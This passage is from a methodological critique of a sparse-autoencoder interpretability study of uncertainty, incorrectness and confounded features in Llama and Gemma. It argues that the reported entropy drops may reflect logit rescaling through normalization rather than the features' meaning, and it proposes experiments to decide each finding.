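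Lower entropy means only that the model is more confident, which is not a benefit in itself. If a distribution has entropy H, its most likely option has a probability of at least e^(−H), and the same bound holds for averages over many questions. After the edit, Llama's average entropy is 0.205, so it gives its preferred answer an average probability of at least 81%. (This assumes the paper uses natural logarithms; with base-2 logarithms the bound would be 87%.) But Llama is right only 63% of the time, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least 18 points on average. Someone who wanted to know when to trust the model's answers might prefer the unedited version.

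The fall in entropy may also have little to do with what the features represent. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons that change a model's confidence while hardly affecting which token it predicts. These neurons lengthen the residual stream in directions that the final output map sends almost to zero. The last normalization step divides the stream by its greater length, which shrinks every logit and makes the model less certain. Removing such a contribution would enlarge every logit and lower the entropy.

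For example, suppose the logits of four options are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The first option has a probability of 61%, and the entropy is 1.05. Multiplying every logit by three raises that probability to 95% and cuts the entropy to 0.22, but the answer stays the same. This resembles the result in Llama, where entropy fell by three quarters and accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, since it would not by itself have produced even a one-point gain in accuracy.

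Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in several models, including the older Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B. When they removed a neuron but held the normalization factor at its original value, much of the effect disappeared. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account with versions of GPT-2 that have no normalization. Removing the three strongest confidence neurons clearly changed the loss of the original models but had almost no effect on these versions. Holding the normalization factors fixed would also test the 55 confounded features. If entropy then no longer fell, the features would be acting mainly through the length of the stream.

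### The findings restated

The table gives each finding at the strength the evidence supports, and the experiment that would do most to decide it.

| Published label | What the evidence supports | Deciding experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty features are essential. | At least one feature that differs with uncertainty has a large effect on accuracy when removed at the last token. | Remove every feature in the class singly, and compare the whole range of effects with that of unfiltered random features of the same frequency and strength. |
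| Incorrectness features are inert. | Most of those tested have little effect on accuracy when removed singly at the last token. Whether they are inert is undecided. | Remove them together, at all tokens, and test whether the change in the logit gap stays within a bound set in advance. |
| Confounded features are harmful. | Removing a screened subset makes Llama much more confident and probably slightly more accurate. The gain in Gemma may be chance. | Count the changed answers, measure calibration, and repeat the removal with the normalization factors held fixed. |

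Two further checks apply to all three classes. The first is to reclassify the features with a correction for multiple tests and keep only those that stay in their class under several entropy thresholds. The second is to repeat the study with another published SAE, which needs no new training. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, lists a version with about 128,000 features as well as the one with 32,768. It also lists several SAE sizes for Gemma-2-9B.

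Two later papers cite the study without retesting its claims. Guo and colleagues cite it as an example of choosing features by observation and then intervening on them, and Huang and colleagues cite it as an example of using SAE features for steering and detection. The uncertainty features are probably the best place for a replication to start, since the missing control only requires ablating features one at a time with the published SAEs.
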